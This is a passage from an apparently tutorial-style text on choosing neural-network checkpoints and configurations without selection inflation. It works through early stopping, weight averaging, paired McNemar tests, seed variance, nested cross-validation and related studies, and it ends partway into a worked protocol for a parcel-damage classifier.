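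If A is really 3 points better than B on the target, it will score higher on the 100 target examples about 75% of the time. The source examples measure A's lead on the source very precisely, but that lead may differ from its lead on the target. This difference is the bias of the source data. If the bias is 2 points against A, A still leads by 1 point on the source and will score higher on the source examples about 99% of the time. If the bias is 5 points against A, B leads by 2 points on the source and will almost always score higher there, and adding source examples will make the wrong choice even more certain.

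The developer doesn't know the bias, but she may have an idea of its typical size. In the table, the bias is assumed to follow a bell curve centred on zero. For the last column, she averages the two measured leads, giving more weight to the one with the smaller expected error.

| Standard deviation of the bias (points) | Picks A with 10,000 source examples | Picks A with 100 target examples | Picks A with both |
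|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 75% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 84% | 75% | 88% |
| 4.5 | 75% | 75% | 83% |
| 10 | 62% | 75% | 77% |

The break-even point is a typical bias of about 4.5 points, which equals the standard error of the target sample. It falls to 2.2 points with 400 target examples and to one point with 2,000. A developer with labelled data from several known sources can estimate the typical bias by checking how much one candidate's lead over another changes between sources, although the next shift may be larger.

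A small target sample becomes less reliable as the number of candidates grows. If 60 equally good networks differ from one another as A and B do, the highest score on 100 examples will be about 7 points too high. Using the source data to cut the list to five would reduce the error to less than 4 points and remove failed runs that a small target sample might miss. But a shortlist helps only if it includes a good candidate, and in the protein task that required extrapolation, shortlisting on the source data might well have removed the best one.

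## Choosing a checkpoint within one training run

A researcher who trains a network only once still has to choose a checkpoint, because a run of 80 passes through the training data can produce 80 of them. Each checkpoint is trained from the weights of the previous one, so the scores of neighbouring checkpoints share much of the same random variation.

A validation set easily rules out the early checkpoints, which are undertrained. It is harder to choose among the later ones, whose scores fluctuate without a clear trend. Some of this fluctuation is real, since each weight update depends on a small batch of examples and can make the network slightly better or worse. The rest is evaluation noise. Suppose the noise that differs between late checkpoints has a standard deviation of 0.1 points. If their underlying accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the reliability ratio is 0.09/(0.09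 + 0.01), or 0.9, and the validation score is a good guide. If the standard deviation of their underlying accuracy is only 0.05 points, the ratio is 0.2, and most of the selected checkpoint's lead is selection inflation.

### Choosing afterwards and stopping early

The simplest procedure is to train for a fixed number of passes, save a checkpoint after each, and keep the one with the best validation score. Early stopping saves computing time by ending the run when the best score has not improved for a set number of passes, called the patience.

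Suppose the validation accuracy after the first nine passes would be 70, 74, 76, 75, 76, 75, 78, 80 and 81%. With a patience of three, training ends after the sixth pass, because the last three scores have not beaten the 76% reached on the third, and the researcher keeps the third checkpoint. Without early stopping, the researcher would have kept the ninth, which scores five points higher. With early stopping, the validation score determines which checkpoints exist as well as how they rank.

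Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, compared the two procedures on the same runs. They trained every network to the end, recorded its scores after each pass, and worked out where early stopping with a patience of 20 passes would have ended the run. They used 26 tabular datasets, each with at least 1,000 examples, and two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The networks for tabular data had one hidden layer and trained for up to 20,000 passes. The image network was a 50-layer ResNet.

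The experiments varied the loss minimised in training, the validation criterion for choosing a checkpoint and the target metric for judging the result. The losses were cross-entropy (also called log loss), PolyLoss, which adds an extra penalty for giving the right answer a low probability, and C-Loss, which limits how much any single answer can add to the loss. The target metrics were accuracy, macro-F1 and MCC. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of each class, so rare classes count as much as common ones. MCC is a correlation between predicted and true classes. The validation criterion was either one of the three losses or the target metric itself.

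Apicella and colleagues measured relative regret, which is the regret divided by the run's best test score. They report its 95th percentile, which only one run in twenty exceeds, so their figures describe unusually bad runs. The figures are also somewhat too high for every criterion, because the best of thousands of test scores is partly due to luck. The table shows the results for networks trained with cross-entropy on tabular data.

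| Validation criterion | Macro-F1 lost, full run | Macro-F1 lost, early stopping | Accuracy lost, full run | Accuracy lost, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 31.2% | 33.5% | 12.5% | 17.1% |
| PolyLoss | 31.2% | 33.7% | 10.5% | 17.1% |
| C-Loss | 21.8% | 38.7% | 19.3% | 16.3% |
| The target metric | 17.1% | 43.4% | 10.4% | 19.8% |

The target metric was the best criterion when the whole run was available and the worst with early stopping. Across the 18 combinations of data type, training loss and target metric, it had the smallest loss, alone or tied, in 13 with full runs but in only two with early stopping. Validation C-Loss had the smallest loss in seven combinations with full runs and in 12 with early stopping. No criterion was best in all 18 under either procedure.

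Using the same loss for training and validation had no consistent advantage in the full runs. With early stopping, it gave the best macro-F1 and MCC on tabular data for every training loss tested.

The reversal probably happens because accuracy and F1 change in steps. In this experiment, a collection of 1,000 examples leaves about 135 for validation, so one more correct answer raises accuracy by 0.74 percentage points. A slowly improving network may need more than 20 passes to gain that answer, and a tie with the previous best doesn't count as an improvement. The loss can change by much smaller amounts, so early stopping based on it is less likely to end a run that has barely begun. The most extreme case was image networks trained with C-Loss. Choosing their checkpoints by macro-F1 lost 3.7% of the best macro-F1 in the full runs and 97.2% with early stopping.

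A patience of 20 passes is very short for a run that could last 20,000. Results with a longer patience should be closer to those for the full run, and the two procedures are identical if the patience is as long as the run. Apicella and colleagues tested only one patience, so their results apply to early stopping with a short patience, not to early stopping in general. Stopping early can also help. In the table, it reduced the accuracy lost with C-Loss from 19.3% to 16.3%, presumably because it removed later checkpoints that C-Loss would have wrongly selected.

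### When the loss rises and the answers improve

For image networks trained with cross-entropy, choosing a checkpoint by validation cross-entropy lost 18.3% of the best accuracy, compared with 1.6% when choosing by validation C-Loss. Early stopping did not change either figure, so the larger shortfall must have arisen because validation cross-entropy ranked the wrong checkpoints highest, not because of the patience setting.

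Csordás and colleagues saw the same conflict on COGS, where loss and accuracy rose together. An invented example with 100 validation questions shows how this can happen. With Apicella and colleagues' settings, C-Loss is 1 − exp(−2(1 − p)²), where p is the probability of the right answer.

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80 | 88 |
| Probability of the right answer when correct | 0.7 | 0.98 |
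| Probability of the right answer when wrong | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Average cross-entropy | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Average C-Loss | 0.28 | 0.10 |

The late checkpoint answers eight more questions correctly than the early one, but it is extremely confident in its 12 remaining mistakes, which account for 98% of its cross-entropy. C-Loss can't exceed 0.87 per question with these settings, so it falls as the number of correct answers rises. A researcher who needs correct answers should use the late checkpoint, though the early one may still be preferable if reliable probabilities matter more.

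Log loss often did well in Schneider and colleagues' searches, probably because it is less noisy than accuracy. However, a less noisy criterion doesn't help if it selects a different checkpoint from the one the researcher wants.

The gap between loss and performance can be wider for agents, language models that carry out tasks over many steps. Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, studied this gap in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks in which an agent types commands and either completes the task or fails. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, on a scripted expert's successful solutions to three types of task, such as cleaning an object and putting it somewhere. They tested it on new tasks of these types and on tasks of three other types, such as heating an object before putting it somewhere.

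Training lasted up to 50 passes, with tests about every five passes. Validation loss was typically lowest within the first few passes and then rose steadily, but success often kept improving long after that, on both familiar and unfamiliar types of task. Ferraz and colleagues saw the same pattern in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science tasks, where the best checkpoints sometimes came near the end of training. They also saw it when they trained the agent to consult records of similar tasks.

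Overconfidence may explain part of this, but the loss also measures something different from success. It depends on how much probability the model gives to the expert's exact next command, but there are often several ways to complete a task. A model that has become confident in one workable approach receives a high loss whenever the expert took another. The loss is also calculated using the expert's earlier steps, whereas an agent performing the task has to continue from the results of its own steps.

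The tests were small, with 73 tasks of the familiar types and 61 of the others. At a success rate of 50%, the binomial standard deviation on 61 tasks is 6.4 points, so it is hard to tell which late checkpoint was really best. The occasional sharp drops late in training may also be partly noise. An improvement that continues over many checkpoints is much harder to explain as noise.

For their main experiments, Ferraz and colleagues trained for a fixed 10 passes through the data in ALFWorld and 30 in ScienceWorld, instead of using validation loss to decide when to stop. They chose these lengths as a compromise between performance, computation and robustness. A fixed length avoids stopping at the loss minimum, but it doesn't select the best checkpoint in each run. A direct way to look for that checkpoint is to test every saved agent on a separate set of validation tasks, which takes much more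 computing than calculating a loss.

### Five checkpoints or eighty

Even with a suitable criterion, saving more checkpoints may raise the best score only by chance. Suo, Wang and Li (2026), in *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, measured how much of the apparent gain carries over to other data. They used SEED, a collection of electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Fifteen people watched film clips associated with three kinds of emotion, and two networks had to recognise the emotion from short windows of the recording. One was a graph network, which models the relations between electrodes, and the other was a simple network with two intermediate layers.

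The researchers saved 80 checkpoints from each run and set aside two pools of clips, A and B. They chose one checkpoint by its accuracy on A, called h_A, and another by its accuracy on B, called h_B. They then exchanged the pools, so that each checkpoint also received a score on clips that had played no part in choosing it. With a_A(h) as the accuracy of checkpoint h on pool A, the two averages are

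selection score = ½ × (a_A(h_A) + a_B(h_B))

exchanged score = ½ × (a_B(h_A) + a_A(h_B))

The selection score can never be lower than the exchanged score, because h_A has the highest accuracy on A by definition and h_B has the highest on B. The change in the exchanged score as the number of candidates grows is therefore more informative than the gap between the two scores. With five candidates, the choice was among passes 16, 32, 48, 64 and 80, and with 80 candidates it included every pass.

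In the first design, all the clips in a run came from one recording session. Each session had 15 clips, with six for training and three each for validation, pool A and pool B. Suo and colleagues rotated these roles five times for each of two sessions per person, which gave 300 runs across the two networks.

Increasing the number of candidate checkpoints from five to 80 raised the graph network's selection score by 6.24 points, but its exchanged score changed by −1.24 points (95% interval −2.67 to 0.26). None of the gain carried over to other clips, though the data don't establish that choosing among more candidates did harm. Each pool contained only three clips, one for each emotion. Windows from the same clip tend to be similar, so a checkpoint that happens to suit one clip can classify many of them correctly at once.

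The set of 80 includes the first 15 passes, when the network is still undertrained, and the set of five does not, which could have affected the comparison. After seeing the first results, Suo and colleagues repeated the comparison using only passes 16 to 80, with 200 random ways of adding candidates. Going from five to 65 candidates raised the graph network's selection score by 4.58 points, but the exchanged score changed by only −0.07, with an interval from −0.78 to 0.66. Lucky early checkpoints were therefore not the main reason the gain failed to carry over, although they may have caused some of the decline in the first comparison.

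In the second design, the researchers trained the networks on one session, used another for validation, and split the third, the target session, into pools A and B. They did this with SEED and two related collections, SEED-IV with four emotions and SEED-V with five, for 276 runs in total. The table shows the results of both designs as the number of candidates rose from five to 80.

| Data | Network | Change in selection score (points) | Change in exchanged score (points, 95% interval) |
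|---|---|---|---|
| SEED, same session | Graph | 6.24 | −1.24 (−2.67 to 0.26) |
| SEED, same session | Simple | 1.96 | −0.16 (−0.66 to 0.39) |
| SEED, across sessions | Graph | 8.06 | 4.47 (1.79 to 7.25) |
| SEED, across sessions | Simple | 5.14 | 4.20 (1.81 to 7.16) |
| SEED-IV, across sessions | Graph | 7.95 | 4.27 (2.00 to 6.53) |
| SEED-IV, across sessions | Simple | 6.21 | 2.20 (−0.18 to 4.89) |
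| SEED-V, across sessions | Graph | 9.08 | 2.75 (0.79 to 4.78) |
| SEED-V, across sessions | Simple | 4.67 | 0.23 (−1.77 to 2.16) |

Across sessions, the graph network kept 2.75 to 4.47 points on the other pool, which is 30 to 55% of the apparent gain. The simple network kept most of its gain on SEED, but its other two results are compatible with no gain. Scoring whole clips instead of short windows gave the same pattern.

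These gains required labels from the target session. When Suo and colleagues instead chose checkpoints using the separate validation session, the effect of having 80 candidates was too uncertain to distinguish from zero in all six cases. Pools A and B came from the same recording of one person, so a checkpoint that suited that recording could do well on both. The gains therefore resemble the benefit of having a small labelled sample from the target population, and they don't show that someone without such labels should save more checkpoints.

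Comparing the two designs can't establish whether the change of session made the differences between checkpoints more real, because the designs also differed in other ways that could have contributed. In the second design, the SEED networks trained on 15 clips instead of six, and their pools held six and nine clips instead of three each. Larger pools alone would reduce the noise and let more of the gain carry over. The graph network's inputs were also standardised with the training data only in the second design. Isolating the effect of changing sessions would require keeping the amount of training data, the size of the pools and the treatment of the inputs the same.

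The intervals describe variation among 15 or 16 participants. Every run used the same seed, so the intervals don't show how much retraining with other seeds would change the results.

### Averaging the weights

Instead of looking for the best moment in a run, a researcher can average the network's weights over many moments. Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble of Averages*, did this with image classifiers that they tested on unfamiliar kinds of images from the DomainBed collections. If θ_t stands for all the weights after adjustment t, and averaging starts at adjustment t₀, the averaged weights are

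θ̂_t = θ_t, for t ≤ t₀

θ̂_t = (t − t₀)/(t − t₀ + 1) × θ̂_{t−1} + 1/(t − t₀ + 1) × θ_t, for t > t₀

They set t₀ to 100. After adjustment 101, the average gives equal weight to θ₁₀₀ and θ₁₀₁. After adjustment 102, it keeps two thirds of the previous average and adds one third of θ₁₀₂. The result is the plain average of all the weights from adjustment 100 onward, but the computer stores only one extra copy of the network. Training continues with the ordinary weights, while validation and testing use the averaged ones.

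Averaging the weights of these networks has nearly the same effect as averaging their outputs, as long as the weights are close together. Near the average, a small change in the weights produces a roughly proportional change in the output. The networks' deviations from the average add up to zero, so these proportional changes cancel when the outputs are averaged, leaving terms that depend on the squared deviations. Arpit and colleagues measured these terms on 1,000 images from an unfamiliar location and found them concentrated near zero, whereas the outputs varied much more widely.

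Averaging raised the mean test accuracy of a 50-layer ResNet over five collections from 64.0% to 66.5%, and that of a larger network with more pretraining from 70.6% to 75.6%. It also helped when training and test images came from the same mix of sources, raising accuracy from 77.1% to 83.6% on one collection of pictures of household objects.

Tran, Nguyen and Pham (2025), in *Leveraging Model Soups to Classify Intangible Cultural Heritage Images*, found smaller gains from averaging selected checkpoints of one run. Accuracy rose by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points, and the largest increase came from classifying seven more of the 749 test images correctly. They also used F1 scores on the test set to choose which checkpoint to report, so their figures aren't unbiased estimates of performance on new data.

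### How much of the better correlation is a shared trend?

Arpit and colleagues also argue that averaging makes validation scores more reliable for choosing the best checkpoint. Their clearest evidence comes from TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photos from four camera locations. They trained on three locations, tested on the fourth, and computed the rank correlation between validation and test accuracy across the checkpoints of each run. The table also includes ensembles, which combine the outputs of six separately trained networks.

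| Test location | Single network, ordinary weights | Single network, averaged weights | Ensemble, ordinary weights | Ensemble, averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L100 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| L38 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| L43 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| L46 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.61 |

The L43 ensemble is an exception, because its correlation fell from 0.59 to 0.38. Chance could easily account for the fall, since each ensemble figure comes from about 16 checkpoints. Even if the checkpoints were independent, the intervals would be roughly 0.13 to 0.84 and −0.14 to 0.74. Across all five collections, averaging raised the correlation for single networks in 19 of 22 test domains.

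Much of the increase within a run could come from the upward trend that validation and test scores share during training. Averaged weights change slowly, so their scores change smoothly. When both scores rise smoothly, they rank the checkpoints in nearly the same order, regardless of how well the validation set can distinguish one checkpoint from another.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose validation and test accuracy both rise linearly by two points over 16 checkpoints, with independent fluctuations that have a standard deviation of 0.5 points for validation and 3 points for test. The expected correlation is about 0.16. If averaging cuts both standard deviations to a tenth, the correlation rises to 0.90. These figures are close to the ones for L100, even though the validation score in this example contains no information about which checkpoint is better except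 that later ones are.

Two other results fit this explanation. On DomainNet, the largest collection, the correlation with averaging was exactly 1 for every test domain, as would happen if both accuracies rose at every check. A researcher could then simply take the last checkpoint. On PACS, a collection of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, averaging changed the correlation from 0.09 to −0.38 when the photos were the test domain. Smoothing the curves makes a trend clearer whether the two accuracies move together or in opposite directions.

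The shared trend could therefore produce most of the improvement in correlation, though how much it did can't be determined from the published correlations alone. A more direct test would choose the averaged checkpoint with the best validation score and compare its regret with that of always taking the last averaged checkpoint. If the two were equal, choosing by validation score would have been no better than taking the last one.

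Comparing separate runs at the same point in training removes the trend over time. Arpit and colleagues did this for PACS and TerraIncognita and found poor correlations between validation and test accuracy, both with and without averaging. These correlations are imprecise because there were only six runs per test domain, each with a different training-validation split. But they provide no evidence that averaging helps a researcher choose between runs, even though it makes accuracy steadier within each run.

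## Checking that a chosen model generalises

Checking a chosen network takes new examples, new training runs or a correction for selection, depending on what the researcher wants to claim.

| Claim | Check | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| This network is as accurate as its reported score | One evaluation on an untouched test set | Labels that nobody can use for choosing |
| The winner is better than the runner-up | A paired comparison on fresh examples | Often thousands of labels |
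| The configuration is good, not just this run | Retraining with new seeds | Several trainings |
| A method did not win just because its developers searched longer | Expected validation performance at equal numbers of trials | Nothing, if they kept all the scores |
| The whole selection procedure works | Nested cross-validation | Often hundreds of trainings |

### Is the network as good as its score?

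To measure generalisation fairly, the researcher fixes the network's weights, the metric and any decision threshold before scoring the network once on the test set, then reports the result, whatever it is. That score is unbiased but still has evaluation noise. For example, a network that scores 90% on 1,000 examples has a standard error of about 0.95 points, which gives a 95% interval from about 88% to 92%.

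Using test scores to decide when to stop training, which checkpoint to keep or when to raise an alarm also counts as selection.

### Intrusion detectors chosen with test labels

*Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) found this problem in research on intrusion detection. The detectors it examined represent a computer's programs, files and network connections as a graph, learn what normal activity looks like, and flag unusual parts of the graph.

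Moon and colleagues inspected the released code of nine systems and found that the developers of four had used test labels for selection. Orthrus and Velox chose checkpoints by test performance. MAGIC set its alarm threshold from test results, and ThreaTrace used test precision and recall to decide whether to accept trained models. Four other systems had selection rules that did not use attack labels directly. The ninth used fixed cutoffs of unknown origin.

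To measure the effect on checkpoints, the researchers trained Orthrus and Velox 40 times each on data from two computers, CADETS and THEIA, and compared seven checkpoints from every run. Their score, ADP, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the attack campaigns with fewer false alarms. The table gives the average ADP under three selection rules.

| Computer and detector | Best test score | Final checkpoint | Lowest validation loss |
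|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS, Orthrus | 0.526 | 0.280 | 0.297 |
| CADETS, Velox | 0.334 | 0.179 | 0.168 |
| THEIA, Orthrus | 0.565 | 0.274 | 0.277 |
| THEIA, Velox | 0.755 | 0.423 | 0.447 |

Choosing by test score roughly doubled the averages. It did not change which detector led on either computer, but Orthrus's lead on CADETS was 0.19 when choosing by test score and 0.10 at the final checkpoint.

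The gain could have been real if the same earlier checkpoint was better than the final one in every run. To check this, Moon and colleagues chose each run's checkpoint by the average test score of the other 39 runs. The resulting averages were within about 0.04 of those for the final checkpoint. Most of the gain therefore came from using the test labels to pick a different checkpoint for each run.

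In a smaller experiment on CADETS, the rule for choosing checkpoints changed how two designs compared, even though neither rule used test labels. The researchers trained a graph network and a simpler linear network ten times each, using only the type of each program, file or connection as input. When they chose checkpoints by validation loss, the graph network had a large lead. At the final checkpoint, the linear network was slightly ahead on average. Validation loss selected the first available checkpoint in six of the ten linear runs, so it may have favoured undertrained networks. A programming error also gave the linear network unintended information about the graph, so the experiment does not settle which design is better.

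### Is the winner better than the runner-up?

Because of selection inflation, a fair comparison needs fresh examples, with both networks scored on the same ones.

Only the examples on which exactly one network is right help to separate them. Suppose A alone is right on b examples and B alone is right on c. If the networks are equally accurate, each of these disagreements is equally likely to favour A or B. The probability that A would win at least b of them by chance is

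p = 2^−(b+c) × Σ C(b + c, r), summed over r from b to b + c

where C(b + c, r) is the number of ways to choose r disagreements from b + c. This is the exact one-sided McNemar test. Doubling p gives a two-sided test, which allows for either network being better.

For example, if A alone is right on 70 of 2,000 examples and B alone is right on 50, A leads by one percentage point. The two-sided p-value is about 0.08, so the lead is not significant at the 5% level.

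To plan a comparison, let d be the share of examples on which exactly one network is right, and Δ the true difference in accuracy. The measured difference has a standard error of about √(d/n) on n examples. It must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. For this to happen in 80% of samples (80% power), the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Solving Δ = 2.80 × √(d/n) for n gives

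n ≈ 7.84 × d/Δ²

With d = 0.06 and Δ = 0.01, this is 7.84 × 0.06/0.0001, or about 4,700 examples.

| True difference | Networks disagree on 3% | On 6% | On 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 9,400 | 18,800 | 37,600 |
| 1 point | 2,400 | 4,700 | 9,400 |
| 2 points | 590 | 1,200 | 2,400 |

If each network were tested on its own sample and both were about 90% accurate, detecting a one-point difference would take about 14,000 examples per network. The paired test needs far fewer, but with 2,000 examples it would detect a one-point difference only about 45% of the time when d is 6%. A non-significant result from a test that small is weak evidence that the networks are equally good.

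### Is the configuration good, or only this run?

A paired test compares two finished networks, but someone who wants to retrain the winning configuration needs to know how much its results vary between runs.

In *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, Reimers and Gurevych (2017) retrained two networks that find names of people, places and organisations in text, using 86 seeds for Ma and Hovy's network and 41 for Lample and colleagues'. Ma and Hovy had reported an F1 score of 91.21% for their network and concluded that it significantly improved on the 90.94% reported for Lample and colleagues'.

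| Network | Reported F1 | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Hovy | 91.21% | 89.99% | 90.64% | 91.00% |
| Lample and colleagues | 90.94% | 90.19% | 90.81% | 91.14% |

The typical run of Lample and colleagues' network did better than the typical run of the other network, which reversed the published ranking. None of the other network's 86 reruns reached the score reported for it.

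Choosing the run with the best validation score would not have ensured a good test score. Across the 41 runs of Lample and colleagues' network, the rank correlation between validation and test scores was 0.229, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.50. The run with the best validation score scored 90.31% on the test set, half a point below the median, while the run with the second-best validation score scored 91.00%.

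Bethard cites this experiment as a risky use of seeds. He argues that changing only the seed covers a small, biased part of what a network design can do, and that a comparison of designs should also vary the other hyperparameters. This is a good objection to general claims about designs, but varying only the seed is the right way to test whether a published configuration will work for the next person who trains it.

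Bouthillier and colleagues recommend varying as many random choices as possible, including the division of the data. Runs that share a fixed choice also share its luck, and averaging more of them does not remove it. If V is the variance of one run's score and ρ is the average correlation between runs, the average of k runs has variance

V/k + (k − 1)/k × ρV

The first part shrinks as k grows, but the second approaches ρV. With a correlation of 0.1, averaging any number of runs is no more precise than averaging ten independent runs.

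In experiments on five tasks, averaging many runs that differed only in their starting weights was at best as precise as averaging two complete repetitions of the procedure, including the hyperparameter search. Varying everything except the search was as precise as averaging 2 to 100 complete repetitions, depending on the task. Producing 100 results took 21 hours with a single search and 1,070 hours with a new search for each. Varying the data split and the seed is therefore a good compromise for most teams, although it doesn't capture the variation caused by the search.

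To compare two methods, Bouthillier and colleagues pair runs of the two methods and count how often method A beats method B. They call A better if it wins often enough (they suggest a threshold of 75%) and the confidence interval for its win rate lies above 50%. If both methods' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, a 75% win rate corresponds to an average lead of about one standard deviation. In simulations with 50 runs per method, this rule missed about 30% of meaningful improvements, while comparing single runs missed about 75%. Its false-positive rate was about 5%, half that of comparing single runs.

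A few seeds are enough to reveal a configuration that often fails, but they give a poor estimate of how much its scores vary. With five seeds and normally distributed scores, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured value. Reporting every score is more informative than reporting only an average and a standard deviation.

### Did one method win because it had more trials?

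The best validation score tends to rise with the number of trials, so *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) recommends reporting expected validation performance, which is the best validation score a researcher should expect after a given number of trials. Plotting it against the number of trials shows whether one method leads only after a long search.

Suppose method A's validation scores average 90.0% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and method B's average 89.5% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. A has the higher expected score after one trial, but if the scores are normally distributed, the expected best score after ten trials is 90.3% for A and 90.4% for B. A researcher with little computing time should therefore use A, while someone with more may do slightly better with B. *Show Your Work* found several published comparisons in which a different amount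 of computation would have changed the conclusion.

A researcher can estimate the curve from trials she has already run. If v₁ to v_N are the N validation scores in increasing order, the original estimate for n trials is

Σ vᵢ × [(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ], summed over i from 1 to N

This is the average maximum of n scores drawn at random with repetition allowed. With scores of 88, 89, 90 and 92%, the estimate for two trials is 90.56%. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimator is biased downwards. Drawing without repetition removes the bias and gives 90.83% in this example, the average maximum of the six possible pairs.

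A biased estimator can be better than an unbiased one for comparing methods. In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better. They attribute this to the importance of low variance and low mean squared error.

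None of these estimators removes selection inflation, because the curve they estimate predicts the best validation score, not the selected model's accuracy on new data. Method B could overtake method A on this curve just because its validation scores are noisier.

### Is the whole selection procedure sound?

Nested cross-validation tests a complete procedure, including its search for hyperparameters. Suppose a researcher compares 20 configurations and uses five parts at both levels:

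1. She divides the labelled data into five outer parts and sets one aside.
2. Using only the other four, she runs five-fold cross-validation for all 20 configurations and picks the best.
3. She retrains that configuration on all four parts and scores it on the part she set aside.
4. She repeats steps 2 and 3 until each outer part has served once as test data, then averages the five scores.
5. She runs the selection again on all the data to get the network she will use.

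Each round takes 100 trainings in step 2 and one in step 3, so five rounds take 505. The final selection takes another 101, for a total of 606. Omitting the inner selection would take far fewer trainings, but it would bring back the bias that Cawley and Talbot measured when researchers chose hyperparameters once using all the data.

The five rounds may choose different configurations, so their average score measures how well the procedure works, not how accurate the final network is. Each round also trains on only 80% of the data, so the average may slightly underestimate the accuracy of a network trained on all of it.

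The outer parts have to match how the network will be used. If it will be used on new patients, all the recordings from one patient belong in the same part. If it will be used at new hospitals, the researcher should set aside whole hospitals. A random split would test the procedure only on patients and hospitals already in the training data.

### The reusable holdout

A researcher with few labels may want to use the same held-out set many times. In 2015, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, which limits how much each use reveals about the set. The researcher never sees the set directly. She submits a network to a program, which compares the network's score on the holdout with its score on data she can examine freely.

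If the two scores are close, the program returns only the score on the open data, so she learns almost nothing specific about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with a small random error. The program also adds random noise to the threshold. With a threshold of two points, a network that scored 91% on the open data and 90.5% on the holdout would get the answer 91%. If its holdout score were 86%, the answer would be close to 86%. Each time the program returns a holdout score, it uses up part of a fixed budget, and it stops when the budget runs out.

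The guarantee assumes that the examples are independent draws from one population, that scores have a limited range, and that every use of the holdout goes through the program. The method works best when the scores rarely differ. A neural network can fit its training set almost perfectly, so comparing holdout accuracy with training accuracy would quickly exhaust the budget. An ordinary validation set would work better as the open data. The method also has trouble with small holdouts, because the random error must be large enough to hide the influence of individual examples.

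### Scoring a shortlist on repeated splits

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a correction called SIREN for language-model systems whose developers have searched over many prompts (the written instructions given to a model). After the search has produced a final shortlist, SIREN repeatedly splits a separate pool of labelled examples in half, much as Suo and colleagues exchanged their selection and scoring pools.

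SIREN splits the examples in half ten times. For each split, it uses the candidates' scores on one half to set their weights, then applies those weights to their scores on the other half. The final estimate is the average over the ten splits. To calculate an interval, SIREN randomly reweights the examples many times and accounts for each example's effect on both the candidates' weights and their scores.

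In a simulation with 50 equally good candidates and 500 examples, the winner's ordinary score was 4.29 points too high on average. Its nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 49.3% of the time, compared with 94.4% for the SIREN interval.

However, the method estimates a weighted average of the shortlisted prompts' accuracies, not the accuracy of the best prompt, which is the only one most developers would use. Each prompt's weight is proportional to exp(s/τ), where s is its score between 0 and 1. The main experiments set τ to 1, so a prompt that scores five percentage points higher than another gets only about 5% more weight, and the estimate is close to the shortlist's simple average.

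On law and mathematics questions, the winner's score averaged 1.85 points above the reference value for the weighted mixture, across 176 combinations of subject, model, search method and budget. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target, the average error was 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN. This suggests that much of the 1.85-point difference came from comparing different ways of using the shortlist. However, the comparison treated the available examples as the whole population, so it can't detect inflation caused by an unusually easy sample.

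SIREN's guarantee requires a fixed shortlist, many independent examples that the search did not use, and weights that change smoothly with the scores. Selecting only the top candidate breaks the smoothness condition, and in simulations with nearly tied candidates it reduced the coverage of a 95% interval to 89.8%. SIREN does not measure how much the result would change if the search were repeated. Nested cross-validation does, but in Zhang and colleagues' comparison it required 20 complete searches instead of one.

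### Reusing validation examples to test an update

Selection inflation can reduce the risk of wrongly concluding that further training improved a model. In *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, Chen and Li (2026) consider a developer who chooses the language model with the highest validation score, trains it further, and wants to know whether the updated model is better. If less of the luck behind the original model's score carries over to the updated model, reusing the validation examples makes the updated model look worse than it is.

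Reuse also saves computation, because the original model's answers to the old examples are already available. With a budget of 256 new evaluations, the developer can compare the models on 256 old examples but only 128 fresh ones, since each fresh example requires an answer from both models.

An estimate that is too low on average could still produce too many false positives. Chen and Li therefore prove a stronger result. With an exact one-sided McNemar test at the 5% level, an update that is no better than the original has at most a 5% chance of passing. This remains true even if the candidates' errors are strongly related. The proof requires several conditions:

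- The examples are independent draws from one population, and every answer is simply right or wrong.
- The developer chose the original model by its highest score on these examples, with a fixed rule for ties.
- The training data, method and seed for each possible update were fixed independently of these examples.
- The same scoring rule applies to both models, and any additional fresh examples come from the same population.

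A developer who looks at the validation errors and designs an update to fix them breaks the third condition. The result also applies only to testing whether the update is better. A test of whether the update is worse would be biased towards finding harm.

In an experiment on sorting bank customers' questions, 24 updates used a beneficial training method and 24 used methods likely to cause harm. The test with reused examples accepted 22 updates from the beneficial group and none from the other. A test with fresh examples and the same budget accepted 21 from the beneficial group and also none from the other. In a second experiment, on producing grammatical forms of words, the test with fresh examples accepted slightly more of the beneficial updates than the test with reused examples.

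Neither experiment established that reuse improves final accuracy. Average accuracy with reuse differed by +0.23 points in the first (95% interval −0.90 to 1.36) and −0.22 points in the second (−0.72 to 0.27). Among 112 earlier updates that had improved test accuracy, 88% were accepted with reuse and 77% with fresh examples. That comparison was retrospective, but it fits Chen and Li's explanation that extra examples help most when an improvement is hard to detect.

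### A protocol for 20 runs and 2,000 examples

Suppose a team has trained a network to recognise damage in photos of parcels, using five configurations with four seeds each. The training photos came from one warehouse, but the team will use the network in another warehouse with different cameras. The team has kept 1,000 labelled photos from each warehouse out of training.

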